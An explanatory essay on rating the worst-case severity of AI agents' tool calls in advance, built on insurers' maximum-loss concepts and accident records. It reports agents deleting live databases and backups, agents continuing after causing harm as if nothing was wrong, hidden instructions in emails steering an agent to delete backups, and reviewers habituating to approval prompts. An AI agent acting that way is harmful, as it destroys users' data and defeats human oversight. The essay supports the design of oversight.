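# Estimating the worst-case consequence of an AI agent's action before it runs

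## What is being estimated, and why before the action runs

Estimating the worst-case consequence of an AI agent's action means judging, before the action runs, how much harm it could do if it went wrong. An agent can delete files, send money or change a live system within seconds, and nobody can look closely at everything it does. If reviewers knew in advance which few actions could cause serious harm, they could focus on those and let the rest through. The estimate is usually a severity tier, one of a few ordered grades that each carry a level of review. The grader, which assigns the tier, may be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model.

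### Agents and tool calls

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself. A chatbot asked how to refund a customer writes instructions, while an agent given the same job issues the refund. Definitions vary somewhat. Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), counts any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, emphasize limited human oversight, which they see as heightening risk because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

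An agent's actions have a standard form, the tool call, which names an operation and gives the specific values to pass to it. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes how the developer's application first sends the model a request and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which at this point is only text, such as the name "send_email" with a recipient and a message body. The application then runs the matching code and returns the result to the model, which either finishes or makes another call. Because the application runs the code, not the model, a grader can assess the completed call before it takes effect.

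The estimate applies to a specific tool call, including the values passed to it. Refunding $20 is a very different action from refunding $20,000, even though both use the same tool.

### Too late afterwards, too many beforehand

Letting an agent work and inspecting the results later takes the least effort and is fine for most actions, but some actions may leave nothing to inspect. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that an agent at the car-rental platform PocketOS deleted the company's live database and its backup in nine seconds.

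Estimating the consequences after an action runs can be too late, because some damage can't be undone. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and analysed the damage in the 207 that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Among the reports that made recoverability clear, 31% of the harms were easy to undo, 29% took real effort to undo and 40% could not be fully undone. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People post about disasters more than about nuisances, so 40% is surely too high for agents' mistakes in general, but unrecoverable harm is clearly not rare.

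Asking a person before every action is the obvious alternative, but it is hard to do when there are many actions. Zhong and colleagues note that an agent may run hundreds of file operations and commands in one session. The guidance in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, comes close to this approach: a human should always be able to deny a tool call, and applications should show confirmation prompts. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is partly because step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

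People who are asked for permission tend to give it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure proves little by itself, because most of the prompts are for harmless commands and a fully alert reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers was a better test. Partway through a coding session, the organisers replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

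There is reason to discount this result somewhat, because the testers had no project of their own at stake and Anthropic published it to argue for replacing the prompts with an automated check. But the stakes were equally low at the start and end of a session, so they don't readily explain the decline, though boredom might. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of the individual prompts. Some of the plan rejections must be matters of taste, but people seem quite able to object when the question is substantial and doesn't come up every minute.

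Evidence from outside the AI companies supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks people who review code changes that agents propose. Approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of changes from the agent Copilot, and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of changes from Devin. But of the reviewers whose rate moved by at least five points, 35% became stricter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that "per-action oversight is already showing strain". It adds that Google DeepMind has raised the possibility of attacks designed to wear reviewers out with requests until they approve anything.

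One proposal is therefore to review actions selectively. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, says that uniform oversight either greatly slows routine work or lets a high-consequence action through. It recommends sorting actions by impact and reversibility, which helps only if the sorting is accurate.

### Severity and likelihood

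Severity is how much harm follows if the action goes wrong, regardless of how likely that is. It is easy to confuse with likelihood because people often use "risk" to mean either.

Suppose a family breaks 20 glasses a year at $5 each, for a loss of $100 a year. Suppose its kitchen also has a 1 in 3,000 chance each year of a serious fire that would cost $300,000. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss, meaning the average over many years or many households, that is also $100 a year. People usually treat these risks differently. The family responds to the broken glasses by sweeping up and buying cheaper ones. It wants a smoke alarm, an extinguisher and insurance before any fire starts, because one fire could ruin it and because it can learn almost nothing about the next fire from years without one.

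Scoring systems that multiply severity by likelihood lose this distinction. In the University of Warwick's *Assessing the Risks*, a health and safety guide, the assessor rates each from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ratings. The most severe injury at the lowest likelihood scores 5, the same as a minor bruise at the highest likelihood.

Suppose one agent formats 1,000 reports a day, and one report in 100 contains a fault that costs $10 to fix. Another agent deletes one old database a day, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a live one worth $1 million. Each loses $100 a day on average. It makes sense to sample the formatted reports and repair the faults, but checking a database is useful only before the deletion, and that takes a minute a day.

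Another reason to grade severity separately is that the likelihood of a mistake depends on the model, its instructions and whatever text it has just read, and may change with the next model release, whereas what a deletion would destroy depends mainly on the target, which someone can look up. The drawback of ignoring likelihood is that a deletion routine with no recorded mistakes gets the same grade as an untried one, so a severity tier will send some very reliable actions to review.

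### Reach and reversibility

Two properties of an action mostly determine its severity. One is reach, which is everything the action can affect, including copies, dependent systems and other people. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, calls much the same idea scope and asks whether the effect stays within the user's own files and accounts or extends to another person, an outside address or something shared. Saving a note that only the agent can read has almost no reach, while sharing a confidential document with an outsider has considerable reach, though each may take only one short call.

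In 42% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could establish the scope of the harm, it extended beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, the user's other files or secrets such as passwords. While installing an add-on, one agent corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, so the user lost every server configuration and access token stored there.

Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action's effects, at what cost and within what time. Owiredu-Ashley treats it as yes or no, so writing a draft is reversible because the user can discard it, while deleting a file from a store that keeps no earlier versions is irreversible. In practice there are degrees. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) distinguishes five classes of action: those that have no effect, those the same user or agent can fully undo, those a further step can compensate for at a bounded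 and knowable cost, those that are hard to recover from, and those that are irreversible.

Having a backup doesn't guarantee that a deleted file can be restored exactly. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. A backup also becomes less useful if other people change the file after it is made. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, a second writer then made a legitimate change, and the researchers restored the saved copy. In all eight such trials, the restored copy erased the second writer's work. A method that merges the versions kept that work and removed the agent's edit in the four trials where the two edits touched different paragraphs. Where they touched the same line, it left the decision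 to a person.

A sent email is at the other end. The sender may be able to delete the stored message, but the recipient may have read it, and a backup can't undo that. A bank transfer falls somewhere between, depending on how much time has passed. Within the hour, the bank may be able to stop it for a small fee. A day later, getting the money back may depend on the recipient's cooperation, and once a fraudster has moved it on, there may be nothing to recover.

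Whether an action can be reversed does not determine how severe its consequences are. A routine email to a customer is irreversible but almost always harmless, while an outage that engineers can fully repair may still seriously disrupt a hospital for an afternoon. Waghmare and Sufi separate reversibility from severity because a remedy may arrive only after people have suffered the harm.

### How to tell whether a grader is any good

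One example can illustrate a few standard measures used to test graders. Suppose a grader sorts 1,000 tool calls and flags some as high severity, and someone later establishes which of the 1,000 were harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 968 | 970 |
| Total | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 8 in 1,000, or 0.8%. The example borrows that number from Anthropic, which had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. Irreversible is not the same as harmful, so the number is only a stand-in, but it shows how rare harmful actions may be. The share is much higher when counting tools instead of calls, since Waghmare and Sufi provisionally label 115 of the 536 tools in their catalogue irreversible, more than a fifth.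 The two counts use different definitions, but agents may also use the dangerous tools less often.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (6 of 30, or 20%). Recall is the share of harmful cases that the grader flags (6 of 8, or 75%). Low precision wastes reviewers' time, and low recall lets harmful cases through. The 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment is human reviewers' recall.

Accuracy is a nearly useless measure here because a grader that flagged nothing would judge 992 of 1,000 actions correctly, while the grader in the table judges 974 correctly.

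AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table allows 8 × 992 = 7,936 pairings of a harmful action with a harmless one. The grader flagged only the harmful action in 5,808 of them and gave both actions the same grade in 2,080, which by convention count as half. The AUC is therefore (5,808 + 1,040) / 7,936, or about 0.86, which is high even though four in five of the grader's flags are wrong.

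The gap comes from the base rate. If 80 of 1,000 actions were harmful and the same grader had the same recall and false-positive rate, it would flag 60 harmful actions and about 22 harmless ones. Its precision would rise to roughly 73%, while its AUC would stay the same. Precision measured on a test set full of dangerous actions is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary traffic.

Kappa measures agreement between graders beyond what chance would produce; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Suppose the "harmful" and "harmless" columns record a second grader's opinion instead of the truth. The two graders agree on 97.4% of the actions, but most of those are actions that nobody would have worried about. Because each grader calls nearly everything harmless, two graders who assigned the same numbers of flags at random would agree on about 96.2%. Kappa is the gain over chance as a share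 of the largest possible gain, which here is (0.974 − 0.9625) / (1 − 0.9625), or about 0.31.

Property insurers and IT departments have faced this problem for much longer. Insurers estimate the largest loss a single event could cause, and IT departments grade changes to live systems before making them. Their records help show how accurate advance severity grades have been where someone later counted the losses, which is the first question about the proposal. The second is whether people or machines can grade agents' actions well enough to decide who should review them.

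## Choosing which worst case to estimate

How bad the worst case is depends on which safeguards the estimator assumes will fail. A fire under a working sprinkler may ruin a few pallets of stock, but the same fire could destroy the building if someone has shut off the water. Property insurers estimate several such cases before they sell a policy, partly to decide how much of the risk to pass to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Each case has its own name, and the cases differ mainly in how much of the fire protection the insurer assumes isn't working.

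### One warehouse, four estimates

Suppose a warehouse and its contents are worth $100 million. A solid fire wall divides them into a part worth $60 million and a part worth $40 million, and a fire starts in the larger part. The table mostly follows the definitions in *6 Fire Loss Scenarios to Review Before It's Too Late* (Korn, 2018), by a property insurance broker. The details of the estimated maximum loss come from *The great confusion in loss estimation* (Sølvsten and Herwig, 2022), an article for the insurance broker WTW. The dollar amounts are illustrative.

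| Estimate | Sprinklers | Fire brigade | Fire wall | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal loss expectancy | All work | Arrives on time | Holds | $1 million |
| Probable maximum loss | One system is off | Arrives on time | Holds | $15 million |
| Estimated maximum loss | All fail | Arrives late | Holds | $50 million |
| Maximum foreseeable loss | All fail | Never arrives | Holds | $60 million |

Korn illustrates the probable maximum loss with a single closed sprinkler valve. In the estimated maximum loss, the sprinklers and alarms both fail and automatic fire doors stay open, but a solid wall can still hold back the fire for at least two hours. In the maximum foreseeable loss, the building holds as much combustible material as it ever does, and nobody fights the fire, which burns until it reaches a fire wall or a wide enough gap, or runs out of fuel.

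Even the maximum foreseeable loss assumes that the wall holds. If the wall failed too, the loss would be $100 million. Korn also leaves out a plane landing on the building. An insurer's "maximum" therefore depends on certain assumptions, and a larger loss is always possible.

The gap between the estimates also shows how much loss the protections are expected to prevent. In this warehouse, sprinklers and firefighters are expected to prevent $59 million of the maximum foreseeable loss, so the sprinkler valves are worth checking. Korn points out that in a wood-frame building without sprinklers, the normal, probable and maximum foreseeable losses could all equal the full value. Such a building has little protection that could fail, so even an ordinary fire could cause the worst-case loss.

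### How an engineer estimates the loss at a chemical plant

The maximum foreseeable loss for a warehouse is mostly a matter of finding the walls. An oil or chemical site takes more work. AXA XL Risk Consulting's *Oil and Chemical Properties Loss Potential Estimation Guide* (2020) tells engineers to assume the most unfavourable conditions at the time of the loss. For fires, it lists factors to weigh and leaves much to judgement. For vapour cloud explosions, in which escaped fuel mixes with air before it ignites, it sets out a calculation:

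1. The engineer finds the largest credible spill, normally the contents of the largest process vessel or of a chain of connected vessels that operators can't readily isolate. Smaller spills of lighter products need checking as well, because they can produce a bigger cloud.
2. The engineer assumes that the whole amount escapes at once and immediately turns to vapour, forming a cylindrical cloud that neither wind nor buildings distort.
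3. Nearby ignition sources don't reduce the estimate. They might set off the cloud while it is still small, but in past accidents large clouds have formed without nearby sources igniting them.
4. The engineer enters the material and the amount into ExTool, a program from the reinsurer Swiss Re. It expresses the energy of the explosion as a weight of TNT and gives the size of three rings, where the blast pressure is 5, 2 and 1 pounds per square inch.
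5. The engineer expects damage of 80–100% in the inner ring, 40–50% in the middle one and 5–10% in the outer one. AXA XL typically uses the higher percentage.

Suppose the inner ring contains property worth $200 million, the middle ring $300 million and the outer ring $400 million. The higher percentages give a loss of 200 + 150 + 40 = $390 million, which is $90 million more than the $300 million given by the lower ones.

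A useful rule from AXA XL is to ask whether the accident could disable a safeguard before letting that safeguard reduce the estimate. Spacing between units, fireproofed steel and drainage count because a fire won't disable them. Sprinklers don't help much in a building that explodes, even if they pass every monthly test, because the explosion may wreck them. Emergency isolation valves may reduce the assumed spill if they can survive a fire and work both automatically and by remote control.

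The calculation is cautious, but it still depends on judgements about what is likely. If a process vessel holds little flammable material, the engineer may consider a broken pipe instead. The engineer then normally assumes that the pipe leaks for only about 10 minutes, because the fuel has usually ignited by then. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the third step, which ignores ignition sources. Engineers also tend to ignore clouds of less than a ton, because nobody has reported a cloud that small exploding.

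Past experience can also mislead. Engineers long assumed that petrol and similar liquids stored below their boiling points could cause only pool fires, so they left these liquids out of explosion scenarios. AXA XL says that assumption may need rethinking after explosions at tank farms, including Buncefield in England in 2005 and Jaipur in India in 2009. Agents have a much shorter accident record than oil depots, so a worst case based only on their known failures is even more likely to miss something.

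Two competent estimators can also get very different results. *Evaluating EML Modeling Tools for Insurance Purposes* (Gustavsson, Shahriari and Lindgren, 2010) compares two brokers' estimated maximum losses for the same Swedish refinery. One broker estimated property damage at 2.39 billion kronor and the other at 6.43 billion. Even for a major breach of the same butane tank, they estimated 1.47 billion and 4.10 billion.

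Some of the difference came from the software, but much of it came from assumptions. For distillation towers, one broker assumed that only the liquid at the bottom could join the cloud, while the other included everything in the tower. The broker with the higher figures used ExTool, which also doubled the share of the liquid that entered the cloud. Gustavsson and colleagues found no set standard for such choices. Both brokers called the result an estimated maximum loss, so a client who saw only the name and the number could not have explained the gap.

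The estimator also has to decide which losses to include. Gustavsson and colleagues left out the cost of interrupted business, although they cite 119 accidents in which it averaged 2.7 times the property damage. Interruption could easily be the larger loss with a deleted database too, since restoring the records might take an engineer an afternoon, during which the company takes no orders.

### Why the estimate needs a probability

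Insurers have been arguing about these terms for decades. In a four-year study reported in *Is "Probable Maximum Loss" (PML) a Useful Concept?* (1969), McGuinness collected definitions from over a hundred underwriters and underwriting executives, and no two fully agreed.

In McGuinness's most striking example, three underwriters in the same branch office defined probable maximum loss differently. One meant the largest percentage of the property that a loss could affect at one time, another meant the largest loss within a specifically defined area, and the third meant the total loss to expect if a fire broke out in the building. For the warehouse above, the first definition gives 60%, or $60 million, while the third might give $1 million. Still, McGuinness noted that the insurer had been outstandingly successful for years, so the confusion can't have been ruinous.

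Edward Black, who ran commercial fire underwriting at the Insurance Company of North America, thought McGuinness was making too much of the wording. He believed all underwriters meant the loss that "probably will happen" if the peril occurs. Black was right that underwriters can word a definition differently and still reach the same estimate, so you can't tell from a count of definitions how far apart their estimates were. But "probably" could mean 51% or 99%, and for a large building the two estimates could differ by tens of millions of dollars.

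McGuinness proposed defining the probable maximum loss from a given peril as the share of a property's value that losses do not exceed in a stated proportion of cases. If 95 of every 100 fires in similar warehouses destroy 40% of the value or less, the probable maximum loss at the 95% level is 40%, or $40 million for the warehouse above. The cases are fires that have already broken out, so the definition measures how severe a fire would be without accounting for how likely one is.

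He called the probability the "major essential" that existing definitions lacked. Without it, nobody can tell whether an estimate was wrong. A single $70 million fire doesn't discredit an estimate of $40 million at the 95% level, because that estimate is expected to be exceeded in five of every 100 fires. If 20 of 100 fires exceeded it, that would be strong evidence against it. If the underwriter had only called $40 million the "probable maximum", there would be no agreed number of larger losses to compare with the record.

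McGuinness didn't think one percentage would suit every purpose. An insurer buys more reinsurance than it needs if its estimates are too high, and suffers too many large claims if they are too low. He therefore wanted each insurer to choose a percentage based on how much its results could fluctuate without endangering it, and guessed that 95% might do for most types of property.

But this definition needs data. McGuinness wanted insurers to group claims by peril and by the building's use, construction and protection, then find the percentage of value that 90%, 95% or 99% of the claims did not exceed. At the time, insurers collected the necessary figures only for dwellings.

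Even a hundred claims leave a lot of uncertainty. *Estimating Probable Maximum Loss with Order Statistics* (Wilkinson, 1982) calculates a probable maximum loss in six ways from the same 100 claims, the largest of which was $576,525. The results range from $434,449 to $988,044, partly because they measure different things. The lowest is an estimate of the 95th percentile, and the highest is an upper limit on the average largest claim in samples of 100. But the 95th percentile alone had a 90% confidence interval from $368,095 to $563,899. A company with records of a dozen accidental deletions could say very little about the worst 5%.

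McGuinness's definition did not end the confusion. Sølvsten and Herwig count nine terms in common use and find no shared standard. They rank the maximum foreseeable loss below the estimated maximum loss, whereas Korn ranks it slightly above. Sources also disagree about which protections to assume are working when estimating the probable maximum loss. The documentation for Aggregate, a software package for modelling insurance losses, describes it as the loss when all critical protection works. Korn assumes that one sprinkler system is off, while Sølvsten and Herwig assume that sprinklers and alarms are ineffective.

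Some insurers estimate the worst case without a scenario, using a rule of thumb such as 80% of the value of the building and its contents, according to *Analyzing the Disconnect Between the Reinsurance Submission and Global Underwriter's Needs* (Buchanan, Afify and colleagues, 2016). In a survey by the same working party, 82% of people who price reinsurance said that a written explanation of how an insurer compiled its exposure figures affected their pricing. They typically received one only 25% of the time.

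### Losses with a stated annual probability

For hurricanes and other catastrophes, insurers do attach a probability to the estimate. A 100-year probable maximum loss is the amount that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any given year. The name can mislead, because losses that large can happen two years in a row. If the risk stays the same and the years are independent, the chance of exceeding that amount at least once in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

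Aggregate's documentation gives the calculation for losses from a single event. If hurricanes strike at random at an average rate of λ a year, and S(x) is the share of them that cause a loss greater than x, the chance of at least one such hurricane in a year is 1 − e^(−λS(x)). The 100-year loss is the value of x that makes this chance 1%. With two hurricanes a year, S(x) is about 0.005, so the 100-year loss is the one that only one hurricane in 200 exceeds. With one hurricane every five years, it is the loss that one hurricane in 20 exceeds, which is smaller even though the hurricanes are just as severe.

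The choice of probability makes a large difference. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund's *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* gives these modelled losses for one portfolio of insured property:

| Return period | Chance of an exceedance in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 2% | $49.35 billion |
| 100 years | 1% | $72.93 billion |
| 250 years | 0.4% | $109.83 billion |

A separate report by the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund quotes a state law that requires the fund to state its probable maximum losses for all three periods every year. Insurance Journal's *TWIA Board Sets $4.3B as 1-in-50 Probable Maximum Loss* (2026) reports that the Texas legislature lowered the minimum funding the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association must have available from a 1-in-100 loss to a 1-in-50 loss, although the storm risk was the same.

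An annual probability is useful for a company that wants to know how much all its agents together might cost it in a bad year. It is less suitable for grading one tool call, because it combines how harmful mistakes are with how often they happen. McGuinness's definition is closer to what a grader needs, since it assumes that something has gone wrong. Both require loss records that few users of agents are likely to have. For now, it is more practical to ask, as the fire engineers do, what would happen if particular safeguards failed.

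### The same choice for a bulk deletion

Suppose an agent is meant to delete 400 closed customer accounts, but a mistake in the tool call selects 40,000 active ones. Before the deletion runs, the application shows the number of accounts and asks a person to confirm. The company also backs up the database every night.

| Assumption | What happens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | The person notices the number and refuses | A few minutes' work |
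| The confirmation step fails | The person approves, and engineers restore last night's backup | $30,000 for downtime and the lost day's changes |
| The backup fails too | The company can't recover the accounts | $5 million |

The agent's password may also serve as an equivalent of the fire wall. If it gives access only to this database, the company's payroll records are safe even in the worst of these cases. AXA XL's rule for safeguards carries over well to backups. A backup should reduce the estimate only if the mistake that destroys the data can't also destroy the backup. The agent deleted the PocketOS backup along with the live database, so that backup should not have reduced the estimate.

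A normal loss expectancy, which assumes that everything works, is a poor basis for a severity tier because the tier decides whether anyone reviews the action. If the grader relies on a person to catch the mistake, the deletion gets a low tier, which may then remove the person. People also miss a lot when they are present, as most of the testers did in Anthropic's experiment. Assuming that everything works is still realistic most of the time and would send very few actions to review, and the resulting estimate may help with budgeting.

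If the grader assumes that the confirmation step fails but the backup works, the tier separates deletions that engineers can repair from those they can't. Reviewers can then concentrate on the unrecoverable ones. This assumption also gives a team a reason to improve its backups, because better backups mean fewer reviews. But the grader needs information on how old the backup is, whether anyone has tried restoring it and whether the agent can reach it. If last night's backup didn't run, today's deletion should get a higher tier even though the tool call looks the same.

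Assuming that the backup fails too makes grading simpler, because the estimate then depends only on what the data is worth and what the agent has access to. This assumption also makes sense when the loss could ruin the company. Korn observes that underwriters of highly protected properties tend to use the maximum foreseeable loss because they usually cover larger amounts at each site and have more to lose. But the assumption also leads to a lot of unnecessary reviews, since deleting any valuable table would get a high tier even if the company had three tested copies elsewhere.

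Deliberate attacks are another reason to assume that both safeguards fail. Sølvsten and Herwig exclude sabotage even from catastrophic loss, their most severe category, and insurers often leave out unlikely coincidences. These exclusions are harder to justify for an agent that reads emails or web pages from strangers. An attacker who hides instructions in an email or page can tell the agent to delete the backup first, so two failures that would rarely coincide by accident could easily happen together.

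For most actions, the grader should probably start by assuming that the confirmation step fails, and count the backup only if it is recent, tested and out of the agent's reach. If the company couldn't survive the loss, the grader should assume that the backup fails too. The grader also needs to record which safeguards the tier relies on, so that someone can raise the tier when one stops working.

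## How insurers' maximum-loss estimates compare with actual losses

Insurers set maximum-loss estimates in advance and later pay the claims, so they can work out how often losses exceed the estimates. No insurer, reinsurer or engineering association seems to have published that comparison for single sites. The public evidence consists of a few well-studied accidents, some tests of brokers' models, and a longer record for hurricanes and other catastrophes. In many of these cases the loss was well above the estimate. That doesn't mean most estimates are too low, because few people write about losses that stay below the estimate.

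### No public scorecard

McGuinness proposed a scorecard for underwriters' maximum-loss estimates in 1969. An insurer would record each underwriter's estimate for a property as a percentage of the insured amount. After each claim, it would subtract that estimate from the percentage actually lost. At least once a year, it would calculate each underwriter's average error and how widely the errors varied, and look closely at the largest errors.

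The average error is a poor test of a maximum-loss estimate, though. Suppose an underwriter estimates a maximum loss of 40% for every building. Of the next 100 fires, 90 destroy 2% of the building's value and 10 destroy 90%. The average loss is 10.8%, about 29 points below the estimate, so the underwriter looks very cautious, even though one fire in ten did more than twice the estimated maximum damage. McGuinness's review of the largest errors would have caught those ten fires, but it would be simpler to count the losses that exceeded the estimate and record by how much.

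McGuinness cited two disastrous fires of the 1960s, at an oil refinery in Lake Charles, Louisiana, and at the McCormick Place exhibition hall in Chicago. Black, the senior underwriter who disagreed with him about definitions, wrote that such examples "could be multiplied many times in any year", but gave no numbers. Hurley, who also reviewed the paper, thought some companies might already be collecting losses as a percentage of value for their own use. If so, the results seem to have stayed private. Sølvsten and Herwig report that insurers are still unwilling to share details of their models, and attribute this partly to competition.

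Brokers have published a few tests of their loss models. In *Fuel Gas Explosion Guidelines*, Barton (1995) checked the explosion model of his employer, the broker Sedgwick, against two accidents not used to build it. In the 1993 accident at Lake Maracaibo, about 3 tonnes of liquid propane escaped on a group of gas platforms, and the explosion killed 11 people. The model estimated $100 million of damage, within a few million dollars of the insurance claim. For the 1992 accident at the La Mède refinery in France, the calculated blast pressures closely matched the damage.

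These are good results, but Barton already knew where each leak had happened and roughly how much had escaped. An engineer estimating a maximum loss has to choose the leak, and that choice can change the estimate by billions. The previous section described two brokers whose figures for a Swedish refinery differed widely. The broker with the lower figure was using Sedgwick's model. Gustavsson and colleagues recalculated five accidents at the refinery with a third, more detailed program and got more damage than the brokers had in four and less in the fifth.

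Gustavsson and colleagues also warn that an analyst can make any of the three methods fit most past explosions. Each has adjustable settings, such as the share of the fuel's energy that goes into the blast, and people seldom know exactly how much vapour was in the cloud. A close fit to a past accident is therefore weak evidence that the method's next estimate will be right.

### Before the storm and just after it

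For hurricanes and other natural disasters, insurers use catastrophe models, which simulate many possible events and the damage each would do to a list of insured property. Insurers use the models before a disaster to get an idea of how much they could lose, and afterwards to estimate quickly how much they have lost (Insurance Journal, 2005). The later estimate ought to be much easier, because the storm's path and strength are known by then. Only the earlier estimate resembles a maximum-loss estimate, but most published comparisons with actual losses use the later one.

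The evidence on estimates made in advance is thin and mixed. Before Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, few insurers trusted catastrophe models, partly because the simulated losses were far larger than any on record. According to the Catastrophe Modelling Working Party (2006), a group of British actuaries, Andrew showed that losses on that scale were at least possible. In this case the models were a better guide than past losses, because insurers had been treating the largest loss so far as close to a limit.

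Hurricane Katrina in 2005, by contrast, caused losses above the estimates. ProgramBusiness' *Katrina drove criticism change and innovation in cat models* quotes Karen Clark, who founded the modelling firm AIR. She said many insurers were very surprised by their losses because the models had not indicated that a storm like Katrina was possible. She called criticism of the models "partly justified", since the estimates for the Gulf region had been too low. This is probably the clearest public case of advance estimates failing, and Clark had little reason to exaggerate it.

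Estimates made soon after an event have also often been too low, as the examples in the table show. The figures for hail and the first two wildfire estimates come from Schneidmiller (2025), in *Examining Loss Estimates*, and the later figure for Los Angeles comes from S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control*.

| Event | Early estimate of insured loss | Later figure |
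|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Andrew (1992) | More than $13 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Hurricane Katrina (2005) | $15–25 billion | Up to $60 billion, in one firm's revised estimate |
| Camp Fire, California (2018) | $6–9 billion | Well over $10 billion |
| Hail in northern Italy | $2.2 billion | Nearly $6 billion |
| Los Angeles wildfires (2025) | Up to $20 billion | About $40 billion |

AIR produced the Andrew figure within hours of landfall, and it was fairly close to the actual loss. The Katrina revision came less than two weeks after the first estimates. The Los Angeles projection was made while the fires were still burning, so it was bound to be rough.

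Schneidmiller was writing about losses that grow, so these events are not a fair sample. He also quotes Steve Bowen of the broker Gallagher Re, who says some early figures fall because the damage proves less widespread than it first seemed, although figures for thunderstorms now rise more often.

The reinsurance broker JLT Re more systematically reviewed estimates of the insurance industry's losses from significant hurricanes since 2004. According to Intelligent Insurer's *The accuracy of risk models is assessed in new JLT Re report* (2018), the firm found that the models did relatively well when wind caused moderate losses. Overall, their estimates tended to be much too low, except for the 2017 hurricanes, where the results were mixed. For Katrina, Ike and Sandy, kinds of damage that the models left out made up a significant proportion of the cost and perhaps most of it. JLT Re found that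 accuracy had improved over the years, but successive estimates for a single storm didn't always get better or closer together.

The models were therefore less accurate for unusual storms, which matter most when estimating a maximum loss, than for ordinary ones. Advance estimates are probably less accurate than this record suggests, because the estimator doesn't know which storm is coming.

The modelling firm Verisk answers this criticism in its *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026), which says that the losses of 2025 may have surprised the market but were no surprise given its models. This is compatible with a bad first estimate for Los Angeles, because a model can include very destructive fires while its users misjudge a particular one. The claim is also weak evidence that the models are accurate, because Verisk's simulations cover 100,000 years and it would be strange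 if none of those years had a fire as bad as the ones in Los Angeles. A better test would be whether losses of that size occur about as often as the model predicts.

### The petrol cloud at Buncefield

Some estimates fail because the estimator is wrong about what can happen. On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England. The vapour spread over about 80,000 square metres, according to ARIA, a French database of industrial accidents, and then exploded. The fires engulfed more than 20 large tanks, and 43 people were injured. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* (2007) says that no major hazard assessment of the depot would have anticipated such a severe explosion.

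*The Buncefield Explosion* (2011) reports that common methods would have given a blast pressure of about 5 kilopascals (kPa), whereas the damage suggested about 200 kPa. In AXA XL's method, described in the previous section, the outermost damage ring ends at 1 pound per square inch, or about 7 kPa, so an engineer would have counted no blast damage at 5 kPa. A pressure of 200 kPa is nearly six times the level at which AXA XL expects 80–100% damage. Using the higher pressure would change the estimate from a fire in the tanks to the loss of everything around them, although the loss would not rise in proportion to the pressure because damage can't exceed total destruction.

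The advisory group had to estimate the 200 kPa from the damage because nobody had measured it directly. Damaged buildings suggested no more than 20 kPa, while trees and lamp posts suggested 100. Crushed cars first suggested up to 100 kPa, and later tests raised that to more than 200. ARIA gives an early official range of 70–100 kPa, at least 14 times the 2–5 kPa from the models. A later article from IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, reports near-universal agreement that the pressure exceeded 200 kPa across the whole cloud. GL Noble Denton (2011), an engineering consultancy, found similar pressures across almost the entire site of the 2009 explosion at Jaipur.

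Engineers expected a cloud in the open to burn without much pressure. A violent explosion normally needs walls to hold in the hot gas or dense pipework to speed up the flame, and Buncefield had little of either where the pressure was highest. It did have trees and undergrowth along a lane. A flame pushes unburned gas ahead of it, the branches stir that gas, and the stirred gas burns faster, which pushes the gas ahead even harder. The advisory group calculated that this could have accelerated the flame to about 400 metres a second and produced a pressure of at least 100 kPa. But it couldn't find one sequence of events that explained everything. For instance, some of the worst-damaged cars stood where the flame should still have been slow. The mechanism is still under debate, according to IChemE's article.

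The history of earlier accidents gives reason to think the Buncefield explosion was foreseeable. The investigation board at first accepted the common view that it was unprecedented, but then learned of other large petrol vapour explosions, including seven incidents with some similarity, which nobody appeared to have investigated thoroughly. *The Buncefield Explosion* argues that engineers could have foreseen the pressure by applying simple methods carefully. That may be right, but it is weaker evidence, because the argument appeared more than five years after the explosion, when the pressure was already known.

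Insurers deliberately leave other events, such as sabotage, out of their estimates. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the modelling firm RMS estimated that insured losses might reach or exceed $52 billion, about three times those from Hurricane Andrew. RMS noted that the scale of the loss had reopened some basic questions, including what a probable maximum loss is.

### Wrong values and missing losses

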